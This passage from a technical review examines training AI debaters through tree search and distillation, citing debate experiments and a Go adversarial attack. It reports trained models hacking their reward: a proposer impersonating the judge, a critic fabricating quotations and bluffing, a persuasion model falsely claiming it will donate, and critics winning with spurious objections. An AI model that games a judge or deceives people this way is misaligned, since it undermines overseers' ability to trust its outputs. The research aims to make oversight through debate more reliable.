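A program could compare every final answer with the labeled one, but some labels were wrong. Guan and colleagues inspected 20 of the problems the search had still not solved and found that 19 had incorrect labels. In mathematics, a wrong label usually does little damage, because few solutions reach the same wrong answer, so the problem drops out of the training data. A debate judge's mistake does more damage to the training loop, because the persuasive false argument behind it can be easy for the search to find.

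Later results cast doubt on how much tree search helps in mathematics. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), from the same series, reached 80.6% on AIME 2024 with a 14-billion-parameter model and credits this to large-scale reinforcement learning in a coding environment. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which training with trees did little better than GRPO, a method that samples a group of complete answers and rewards those that beat the group's average. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls using search in reinforcement learning a largely open research area.

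### Conversations with simulated users

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, applied search and distillation to whole conversations. One model offered emotional support in Chinese, and the other tried to persuade someone to donate up to $2 to charity, the kind of task GDP-Zero had attempted without training.

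Each search alternated between the model and a simulated user, a second language model trained on records of similar conversations. At each turn, the model proposed three replies and the simulated user answered each one once. The search kept at most 81 nodes at any depth, and in the charity task it kept the conversations in which the user sounded most positive. A program assigned the reward only at the end. In the charity task it read the donation from the user's last message, and in the support task it checked whether the user still had negative feelings to express.

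Wang and colleagues extracted pairs of replies from these trees and trained on them with the DPO loss. To preserve what the model had already learned, they also included ordinary conversations from the original training data, with pairs of new replies ranked by a reward model. They then tested the results in 128 conversations with the simulated users.

| | Support: user fully engaged | Charity: average donation |
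|---|---|---|
| Before search and distillation | 64.1% | $0.58 |
| Best of 3 replies at each turn | 65.6% | $0.73 |
| After distillation | 80.5% | $1.29 |

Conversations stayed about the same length. The distilled policy also did better than choosing the best of three replies during the conversation, so training on the deep search helped more than running this shallow one. This study is the closest to debate of the three in this section, because the value of a reply depends on what another speaker says next.

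It also had no exact checker. The program could read a donation correctly, but a simulator played the donor, and that simulator supplied both the training signal and the test. A model that had learned the simulator's quirks would get the same scores as one that had become more persuasive. The tests with people were small and covered only the support model. In one, five people used the old and new versions for a week, which produced 19 usable conversations. They rated the new version 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness and the old one 7.0.

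This kind of reward can teach a model to make false statements, as one of the paper's example pairs shows. In the preferred reply, the model says it will probably donate $2 itself and asks the user to do the same. The rejected reply is a polite "You're welcome!" The model presumably has no $2 to give. The search favoured the false statement because it led to a donation, and the conversation included no opponent who could have pointed out that it was false.

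### Board-game searches as training text

Molfetta and colleagues' Self-Play Search Distillation trains a language model on written accounts of another program's searches. For each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, the researchers trained an AlphaZero-style program, which ran 50 simulations at each position. Software then described the chosen move in words, with at most one alternative and one reply by the opponent, and checked every line exactly by replaying it under the rules of the game. The language model never guided the search, so this was one round of distillation from a fixed expert, not expert iteration.

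The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the accounts directly. In their main method, the model instead writes its own answer $y$ to a position $x$ without seeing the account $e$. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, does see the account and gives a probability $q$ for every possible next token $u$. The main text gives the loss at each token as

$$\sum_u q(u\mid x,e,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{q(u\mid x,e,y_{<t})}{p(u\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

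This loss trains the model, on text it has written itself, to choose words as if it had read the results of the search. The exact training method is uncertain, because an appendix lists a blend of this loss and another for the main experiments and reports that training collapsed with this loss alone.

The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The mathematics score is the average over six benchmarks.

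| Training | Mathematics | Wins in unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% |
| Fine-tuning on written searches | 30.3 | 20% |
| Main method, moves from a rule-based bot | 33.9 | 35% |
| Main method, written searches | 36.6 | 45% |

Surprisingly, board games improved mathematics scores, but the search explains little of the improvement. Imitating the rule-based bot, which did not look ahead, produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points. The other 2.7 points come from a comparison with a single random seed. The gain also appeared in only some models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 19.5 to 19.2, and Qwen3-8B, when allowed to reason at length before answering, went from 74.9 to 75.0.

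The contrast between the two training methods may matter more for debate. After plain fine-tuning, the 4B model produced legal moves only 34.9% of the time, down from 65%, and its results in unfamiliar games peaked early and then declined, which Molfetta and colleagues attribute to forgetting. They point out that fine-tuning teaches a model about the positions an expert reaches, which differ from those a weaker player reaches. A debater trained only on debates in which both sides searched would have the same problem when it had to argue without search.

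### Losing other arguments

Repeated rounds of search can eliminate good moves as well as bad ones. Suppose Bob has two refutations, each with a probability of 0.1%, and the judge accepts both but always scores the first slightly higher. With perfect best-of-32 distillation, the second rises to 3% in the first round and 23% in the second. By the third round, nearly every set of 32 samples includes the first refutation, so the second disappears. Alice then has only one argument to prepare for. If she finds an answer to it, Bob may have to rediscover the other refutation, starting from a probability much lower than 0.1%.

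Visit shares slow this down because the runner-up keeps part of the target, but paraphrases can distort the shares. If 20 wordings of the sample-size complaint get 2% of the visits each, together they make up 40% of Bob's training target. Zhang and colleagues show that paraphrases also waste search effort. In their simplified model, if every weaker strategy has $m$ equivalent wordings, a search that counts each wording separately loses $m$ times as much reward in the long run as one that shares counts between them.

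Their remedy uses the language model's internal representation of an argument to estimate how familiar the argument is. Each time a representation comes up, a small network trains to predict a fresh list of random $+1$s and $-1$s. After $n$ appearances the best prediction is the average of $n$ random lists, whose mean squared size is about $1/n$, and similar representations get similar predictions. The search estimates its visit count from this size, and training favours lines of reasoning that are still unfamiliar. Compared with standard MCTS, using the method in both training and testing raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.0 points for one model and 4.4 for another. In debate it would have the same weakness as the similarity measures described earlier.

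### Copying a move without its follow-up

A policy can also learn the first half of a plan and not the second. In the speed-camera debate, suppose a search finds that mentioning the road closure wins because the footnote can follow, and distillation raises the closure from 1% of Bob's replies to 90%. If he still cites the footnote only 1% of the time, he wins

$$0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.05=1.4\%$$

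of these debates, down from about 5% when he relied on vague complaints. The search was right about the best move, but it was the best move only for a player who could carry on as the search did. Bob would have to cite the footnote more than 5% of the time for the closure to be worth mentioning.

The training loop could easily produce this mismatch, because it stores examples only from positions that the debate reaches. If Alice also searches, she finds that denying the closure's importance loses to the footnote, so she concedes the point or changes the subject. Bob then gets no practice at answering the denial. When Alice later argues without search, she may well deny the closure's importance, and Bob won't know how to answer.

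One solution is to also train on well-explored positions inside the tree, including the one where Alice has just made her denial. Another is to let the two policies argue without search and then search from the positions they reach, as Anthony and colleagues did in Hex.

### Forgetting how to refute lies

Irving and colleagues worry that honest debaters trained by self-play will forget how to expose lies, and the same worry applies to this loop. Suppose a certain lie wins 90% of the time if Bob fails to refute it and 10% if he succeeds, while an honest answer wins 50%. Lying then wins more often than honesty whenever Bob refutes the lie less than half the time. If he starts by refuting it 95% of the time, and that rate falls by a tenth of its current value in each round without practice, lying becomes the better strategy again after seven rounds. Alice goes back to it, Bob relearns the refutation,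 and the cycle repeats, so stopping training at the wrong point in the cycle would produce a debater that lies.

Search alone doesn't prevent this. When Bob looks ahead, Alice's imagined replies come from her current policy, which no longer produces the lie, so the lie never appears in his search for him to refute.

The usual remedy for such cycles is an *opponent pool*. The trainer saves a copy of the debater at regular intervals and plays the current version against these copies in some debates. If four of 20 copies tell the lie and a quarter of all debates use the pool, Bob faces the lie in 5% of debates, or 500 times in a round of 10,000. Because the current Bob plays these debates, the judge's verdicts reflect his present ability, unlike those in stored transcripts from earlier rounds. The trainer can also choose the copies that beat Bob most often, and use the pool to generate some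 of Alice's candidate moves in Bob's searches.

A pool of saved copies contains only lies that earlier versions told, and copies from one training run are likely to share blind spots. If none of them found the refutation of a lie, Bob will also lose to the old copies that tell it, and practice against them will teach him to give in. Assigning one debater to argue for a different answer, as in the MNIST game, would supply lies that no saved copy tells. But on a question nobody can check, the trainer would not know which debater had the false answer.

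## Language debate experiments with shallow search or none

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to run the full loop of search and distillation on natural-language debates, although a company could have run one without publishing it. Kenton and colleagues listed no such experiment when they reviewed earlier work on training debaters in August 2026. Some existing experiments train the debaters but compare only a few alternative speeches at a time, while others search a tree of speeches but never train on the result.

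### Several responses to the same transcript

Kenton and colleagues' training runs, in which Alice solves mathematics problems and Bob criticises her solutions, contain very little search. The debater is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge, which votes eight times on each debate, is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

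To train every turn of the debate, they used a method they call *prefix-then-diverge*:

1. Pick one turn of the debate at random.
2. Play the debate once up to that turn. This part is the prefix.
3. Sample several different responses for the chosen turn.
4. Play each response on to the end of the debate, sampling every later turn once, and collect the judge's votes.
5. Update the policy on the responses from step 3 only, and treat the prefix as fixed.

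This resembles a search one move deep, with the prefix as the root, the responses as the candidate moves, and one rollout per candidate. Because all the candidates follow the same transcript, differences in their rewards come from the responses, the later turns or noise in the votes, not from differences in how hard the question was.

Prefix-then-diverge lacks most of what makes a search useful. It never looks for the strongest answer to a candidate. Suppose Alice rebuts Bob's critiques, and she finds the right answer to a certain bad critique in one debate out of ten. Each time Bob tries that critique, there is a 90% chance that her one sampled rebuttal misses the problem and Bob gets a high reward. Averaging the eight votes reduces the judge's noise on that transcript, but not the luck of which rebuttal Alice wrote. MCTS would return to the critique because it scored well, try more rebuttals,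 and lower the critique's value once it found the right one. Prefix-then-diverge also has no value function, and its rewards go straight into an ordinary reinforcement learning update, with no improved move for the policy to imitate.

Bob speaks only once in these debates, so he would have to fit the whole refutation into a single critique. He could not raise the road closure, wait for Alice to deny it and then cite the footnote, as he does in the speed-camera example.

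### What the critic added

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the same judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program rewarded her for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper bound. The table shows peak accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
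| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the ceiling. The paper estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warns that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The estimate is based on four debate runs with somewhat different settings and three runs without a critic.

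Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept her accuracy near its peak for many more training steps. This matters more than the two extra points, because a trainer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The transcripts show that when nobody answered Alice, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

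In another experiment, the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. This greatly reduced accuracy on new problems when the reward was for correct answers, but the ability to win the judge's approval carried over much better. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the question. If this also holds for arguments, a policy distilled from search could learn a trick from a few examples and use it in many debates, while each refutation it learned would apply to fewer.

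### When the critic wins too easily

Bob had a word limit. In early runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. If Alice loses whether her solution is right or wrong, she is difficult to train because right solutions earn her no more reward than wrong ones.

The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew as players went further over the limit. Training was stable under all three, although at 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. They concluded that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A drawback of the limit is that Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a weak judge.

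A word limit would be at least as important in a debate search as in ordinary training. Ordinary training took some time to make Bob verbose, but a search without a limit would select the longest critiques as soon as a few appeared among its candidates. The limit removes overlong critiques from the tree, but it also removes any refutation too long to fit.

Instructions restrained Bob much less than the word limit did. One version of his prompt told him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice. After training with either prompt, Bob rarely conceded, and he either pointed to real gaps in the reasoning or quibbled about the wording of the problem. His reward was one minus Alice's, so confirming a correct solution could only lose him votes.

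Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In Wells and colleagues' experiments, the proposed solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Their starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think its private reasoning therefore had to be limited to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

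Solutions can improve even while verdicts get worse. Suppose a harsh critique reduces the judge's votes for a correct solution from 90% to 30%, and for a wrong one from 50% to 5%. The judge now rejects both by majority vote, so every verdict on a correct solution is an error. But Alice's reward is still six times as high for a correct solution as for a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. The gap between the two rewards has shrunk from 40 points to 25, so she learns more slowly or needs more votes. If the critic became harsh enough to win every vote, the gap would vanish, as it nearly did in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

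The accuracy of Alice's answers is the more important measure in debate experiments, because users receive her answer and not the verdict. But a trainer who can't check the answers must rely mostly on the debates, and a critic who wins with spurious objections makes the debates harder to interpret.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N adds a selection step, in which only the highest-scoring of the debater's $N$ speeches goes into the debate. Khan and colleagues used it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters could read a story and the judge could see only the passages the debaters quoted. To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, the researchers either selected among several speeches or had a debater revise a draft in response to a critique.

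Each speech needs a score before the opponent has answered, so Khan and colleagues put a placeholder where the opponent's speech would go and asked the judge to score the result. In the drug debate, this method would select the rebuttal about the trial's funding, which is better only until Alice replies. Increasing $N$ strengthens the preference for such speeches.

Even so, debate gave more accurate verdicts than hearing from one side, and its advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this relationship was ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4, and that the judge agreed with the strongest one-sided debaters more than 90% of the time, which made the one-sided baseline easy to beat. The advantage also weakens when the judge can read the passage,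 so part of it came from the debaters finding useful quotations rather than from better checking of arguments.

A search can also select among instructions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves prompts that tell a debater what strategy to use, and gives each prompt an Elo rating from its debates. In one example, an early prompt beginning "You invent data" is rated 332, while a later one that tells the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic is rated about 645. Such a search can find a winning style, such as claiming authority, that both sides of a debate can use. But a general prompt can't contain a refutation, because refutations depend on the particular question.

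### Two speeches at every turn

Training debaters to win does not always make their debates more informative. Anthropic (2023) described an early effort in which debaters learned by self-play and the judge learned from questions with known answers. Each debate was a single transcript, with no tree of alternatives. According to Arnesen and colleagues, this effort did not significantly increase the judge's accuracy. Their own experiment, at New York University, did, and its training method is the published method most similar to search and distillation in debate.

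The debates were about questions on stories from the QuALITY reading-comprehension dataset. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each gave two speeches, and both wrote at the same time in each round. The debaters were copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, first trained on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story the debaters quoted.

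The researchers needed the judge's confidence to be reliable because it would serve as the training signal. The unmodified model gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone debater 72% of the time, although such debaters defended the right answer only half the time. The researchers fine-tuned the model on human verdicts from earlier studies, then measured its confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name. They did not train it on the new debaters' speeches.

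To compare speeches, they used *branching rollouts*. They chose one side as the target and sampled two speeches each time it had to speak. The opponent answered each branch separately. The target spoke twice, so each tree contained four finished debates. The reward for a second speech was the judge's confidence in the target's answer at the end of that debate. The reward for a first speech was the average over the two debates that followed from it. Each tree gave three pairs of speeches, one from the first turn and two from the second. With 1,252 questions and a tree for each side, that came to 7,512 pairs in each round of training.

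Standard DPO would record only which speech in a pair was better. Arnesen and colleagues turned the difference in reward into a target probability. If the speeches $y_0$ and $y_1$ have rewards $r(y_0)$ and $r(y_1)$, then the policy should prefer $y_0$ with probability

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma\,[\,r(y_0)-r(y_1)\,]\big),$$

where $\gamma=7$ and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. For example, if the debates after one opening end with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, and those after the other with 0.5 and 0.3, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. The target is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 80%. Training then adjusts the policy until its own preference, computed as in ordinary DPO, comes close to 80%. A near tie gives a target close to 50%, so small and possibly accidental differences have little effect. A small extra term makes the better speech more likely in absolute terms,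 which guards against the tendency of DPO to lower the probability of both.

They also tried the logarithm of the confidence, and its log-odds, as the reward. Debaters trained on the plain confidence narrowly beat both.

This procedure averages over the debater's own later speeches, whereas a search would choose the better one. Suppose one opening leads to two debates that both end at 0.55, while another leads to 0.90 if the debater follows up well and 0.10 otherwise. The averages are 0.55 and 0.50, so the first opening gets a 59% preference, even though a debater who could choose its follow-up would get 0.90 from the second. Bob's mention of the road closure has the same problem.

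A second round of training can partly correct this. In the pair of follow-ups, the good one has a target of more than 99%. If the policy learns to give it 80% of the time, the risky opening becomes worth $0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.10=0.74$, and new branching rollouts would favour it. Information about a good follow-up therefore moves back one turn per round of training, whereas MCTS can move it back within a single search. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds, restarting each time from the same initial model. They kept the old pairs alongside the new ones, so outdated comparisons would still have had some influence.

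The fully trained debater won an estimated 67% of debates against an average debater in the study, up from 31% before DPO, and beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the untrained ones ($p<10^{-6}$), even though the rewards never depended on which answer was correct. Training a lone debater to persuade the same judge did not produce this improvement.

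Its trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the untrained ones, while lone debaters quoted less and repeated themselves more after training. The debaters' win rates with the judge they trained against had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with GPT-4o, which they had not trained against. For lone debaters the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that more of what they had learned worked only on the original judge.

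The researchers then tested how much of the benefit came from debaters answering each other, by giving the judge several kinds of transcript.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One debater alone | 68% |
| Each debater alone, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Both debaters together, neither having read the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from the judge hearing the best case for both answers, and letting the debaters respond to each other added only two points. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that either the debaters were not refuting each other well or the judge did not benefit from their refutations. So training with a small tree improved the debaters' use of evidence, but there is little sign that it improved their refutations.

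### A full tree without training

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, describes the most thorough search with look-ahead to the opponent's reply in language debates. They built whole debate trees to predict the effects of training without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each finished debate's score was the probability that a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave to the word "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

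With all the scores in hand, the researchers could calculate what best-of-$n$ would choose for any $n$ without sampling again. Rank the $N$ candidates by score, with 1 for the lowest. If a debater draws $n$ of them with replacement and keeps the best, the candidate with rank $k$ is chosen with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

The first term is the chance that none of the draws ranks above $k$, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With 50 candidates and $n=10$, the top candidate has an 18% chance of being selected, and the top five together have a 65% chance.

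The calculation starts at the end of the tree. In a debate without rebuttals, the critic prefers the critiques that leave the solution with the lowest scores. If $P_m(c\mid a)$ is the probability that a best-of-$m$ critic picks critique $c$ against solution $a$, and $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score, then the solution's value is

$$V_m(a)=\sum_c P_m(c\mid a)\,J(a,c).$$

The proposer then applies best-of-$n$ to these values. This scores each solution against real critiques instead of the placeholder that Khan and colleagues used, and $m$ controls how thoroughly the critic searches for damaging critiques. Rebuttals add another level in the same way.

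The test used 28 difficult questions drawn from programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles, but on the programming problems it lowered accuracy while the win rate rose. Adding a critic prevented this. Giving the proposer more private thinking did not have the same effect on the programming problems or the puzzles, so the benefit there did not come just from a larger token budget. In Lean, extra thinking helped more than debate did.

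Having the critic choose the best of ten critiques, however, changed accuracy very little compared with using a typical critique, and the same was true of rebuttals. The researchers call the result inconclusive because stronger selection makes the calculation depend on a few extreme scores, and they had too few questions to detect a small benefit. If the result held up, it would weaken the case for tree search, whose main advantage is finding each side's strongest reply.

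A follow-up comment on the post compared two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many typical critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging critique helped very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. This suggests that a search could benefit from extra samples even when picking the strongest reply adds nothing, because averaging makes the score less noisy.

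The overall result also hides differences between questions. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, because it more often found an input on which the program failed. It hurt on one other problem, because no critic could find such an input and selection favoured other kinds of objection.

One of the published examples shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. A program is supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, but it uses a wrong formula. In one critique, the critic tries several small cases, finds that the formula seems to fit all of them, and objects anyway. The judge still gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic tries a network with a centre and two outer points, claims that the right answer is 4, and notes that the formula gives 6, and the judge's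 score drops to zero.

The post presents this critique as a successful counterexample, but its calculation is wrong. The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one outer point and the second returns to the centre. From there, each attempt to reach the other outer point succeeds half the time and each failure takes two steps, so reaching it takes three more steps on average. The critique convinced the judge to reject the program, which was the right decision because the formula does fail on this input. But a search that used only the judge's score would reward this critique as much as one with the correct figure.

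Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary training runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, and they judged it essential to train both sides. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of 50 solutions to one problem can't teach a proposer a trick that works on every problem, which Arcadia Alignment lists as a limitation of its method. In training, Alice can learn such a trick over thousands of problems, and a fixed Bob never adapts to it.

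The full tree takes about 52,500 speeches and costs about \$500 per question, so a single round of training on 10,000 questions would cost about \$5 million. The researchers mention MCTS as a cheaper way to approximate the tree, but they preferred the full version because it let them vary $n$ and $m$ afterwards. MCTS would not have allowed this, because the branches it explores depend on how strong each player is. A training loop would not need to vary $n$ and $m$, so this objection to MCTS would not apply.

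To save money, they also stopped the debaters from reasoning privately before they spoke. Critics therefore worked out their objections in front of the judge, often raising two or three false ones before a valid one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Private reasoning might make good critiques more common and change how much selection helps.

### Whether later rounds help

Deep search is useful only if later speeches change the verdict. Rebuttals make up about 95% of the speeches in Arcadia Alignment's trees, so leaving them out would cut the compute by a factor of about 20.

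Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with prompted models and no training. A proposer solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a critic decided whether to agree with the solution. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker judge ruled on whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, debate made the verdicts clearly more accurate than when the judge heard only the proposer. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, accuracy did not change.

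The successful pairings differed from the unsuccessful ones in two conditions. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself, whereas judges in the unsuccessful pairings tended to summarise what they had read. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined when it heard only from the proposer, but in 16–31% when there was also a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

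In the pairings where debate helped, removing the speeches after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. Results from other experiments are more mixed.

| Experiment | Speeches added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | A second speech from each side | None on the judge's accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues | Rebuttals from both sides | None measurable |
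| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Alice's rebuttal | None in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Alice's rebuttal | More accurate verdicts and solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Proposer's rebuttal | Better on programming and puzzles, worse in Lean |

If later speeches never changed the verdict, a search two moves deep, over answers and critiques, would rank the answers as well as a deeper one. Elasky and colleagues suggest using only an answer, a critique and a verdict to label a single answer with little compute.

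But those experiments measured the effect of typical rebuttals, while a search looks for exceptional ones. If one rebuttal in 50 would reverse the verdict, adding one sampled rebuttal would change 2% of verdicts, which is within the range they observed. A search that tried 50 rebuttals would have about a 64% chance of finding one that reverses the verdict.

They also say they did not test training, where speeches could matter even if they rarely change a verdict, because a rebuttal can discourage bad critiques. Suppose an invented error wins Bob 60% of debates if Alice can't answer and 20% if she can, while an honest critique wins 40% either way. A prompted critic that seldom invents errors will do about equally well with or without rebuttals. But a critic trained without rebuttals will learn to invent errors, and one trained with them will learn not to. In a discussion of an earlier version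 of the work, Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test debate under optimisation.

Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under 50 words, shows part of this effect. In debates with one critique, Bob learned to bluff by fabricating quotations, falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem and writing in capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Adding Alice's rebuttal raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge. But Bob kept bluffing, and Alice's rebuttals became just as aggressive. The improvement seems to have come from the judge, whose evaluations returned to the mathematical details.

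The need for later speeches also depends on what the judge can check. In Elasky and colleagues' tasks, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so it could test a critic's counterexample without another speech. In the speed-camera debate, the judge has not read the report and can't settle the dispute over the road closure until Bob cites the footnote. Arnesen and colleagues' judge could not read the story either, yet their debaters' second speeches made no difference. No one has tested whether stronger debaters would make better use of a second speech in that setting.

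## Whether search finds refutations that self-play misses

The case for search is that it can credit a move for a later one that self-play seldom reaches. In the speed-camera debate, Bob seldom gets from the road closure to the footnote in self-play. A search that finds the footnote explores that line more and more often, which raises the closure's estimated value towards that of a certain win before Bob chooses his speech.

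Search also concentrates verdicts on the choices that are hard to decide between. Suppose two of Bob's 32 replies win about half the time and the other 30 win one time in ten. Spreading 800 verdicts evenly gives each reply 25, and the standard error of the difference between the two good replies' win rates is 14 percentage points. A search that gives each weak reply 10 verdicts and each good one 250 cuts this error to 4.5 points. Reaching the same error with evenly spread verdicts would take 8,000 of them.

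There are four main reasons to doubt that these advantages would help an honest debater as much as they help a Go program.

### The liar searches too

Alice and Bob get the same search. If Alice is lying, search improves both her evasions and Bob's rebuttals, and either side could gain more.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simple game in which both debaters play optimally, as they would with a perfect search. The world consists of features that the debaters know and the judge does not. The debaters take turns revealing $N$ features each. They reveal only true ones, on the assumption that the judge could check and punish a false claim. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that a debater picked it for a reason. A debater scores better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief.

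In one version of the game, the features are independent pieces of evidence. Each piece then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other), and each debater does best by revealing its strongest evidence. If the log-odds of the truth start at $p_0$, they end at

$$p_0+E_H-E_L,$$

where $E_H$ and $E_L$ are the total strengths of the best $N$ pieces that the honest debater and the liar can find.

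For example, let $p_0=0$ and $N=2$. The honest debater has evidence of strengths 4, 1 and 1, and the liar has evidence of strengths 2 and 1. Without search, each side overlooks its strongest piece. The judge's final belief in the truth is as follows.

| | Liar overlooks its best evidence | Liar finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater overlooks its best evidence | 73% | 27% |
| Honest debater finds it | 98% | 88% |

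If both sides search, the judge's belief in the truth rises from 73% to 88%, because search adds 3 to the honest total and 2 to the liar's. If the liar's overlooked evidence had strength 4, search would add 4 to the liar's total, and the judge would end up undecided. Search therefore favours the truth when the honest side's overlooked evidence is stronger than the liar's. Irving and colleagues claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, but this compares the best moves available to each side, so it does not settle which side has overlooked more. In a real debate, the liar's overlooked "evidence" could also be a phrase that exploits the judge's biases.

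Even perfect search can't make up for a debate that is too short. Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal play in a debate of length $N$ leads to the truth when the answer depends on at most $N$ features. With one more feature, the judge can be completely wrong in the worst case. Suppose a claim is true only if five independent conditions hold, each of which the judge thinks has a 50% chance of holding. All five hold, but the honest debater has time to show only three. The judge then gives the claim a probability of $1/4$, as long as the liar doesn't mention the other two conditions.

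A liar can also stall by repeatedly raising unlikely problems that do exist. The honest debater has to use a turn on each one, pointing to an equally unlikely fact that resolves it, until the debate runs out of turns. Deeper search would make the liar better at stalling, so a trainer who adds search may also need to add turns. One warning sign is a large change in the result when the debaters swap speaking order. In the model, the debate's error is at least half the amount that speaking order can change the judge's final belief.

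Honest debaters might have another advantage if models argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, using four language models and 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each model for its view several times in different words, and dropped any question that a model answered inconsistently. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view.

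The judge may explain much of this difference. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who argued for it. If the judge shared the debaters' views, which is plausible for models trained on similar text, debaters would win more often when arguing for what they believed, even if their arguments were no better. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing the debater's view and rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying might lead to more elaborate arguments, as it does in people.

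The questions also had no agreed answers, so the study can't show an advantage for the truth. A model with a false belief would presumably argue better for that belief. When the researchers described a judge who leaned toward the opposite view, the models often chose to defend the judge's side instead of their own. They did this without any training to win, and debate training could strengthen the tendency.

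### Blind spots in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play with MCTS, much as AlphaZero did. It plays far better than any person, so one might expect its training to have exposed any simple weakness.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo used one visit per move, which is almost no search, and 973 out of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the ring. KataGo misjudges whether such a ring is safe, a mistake that amateur players easily learn to avoid.

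KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from hand-written positions based on the attack. The original attacker then won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo used one visit, and none of 400 when KataGo searched. But after more training against the new version, the attacker could beat it too.

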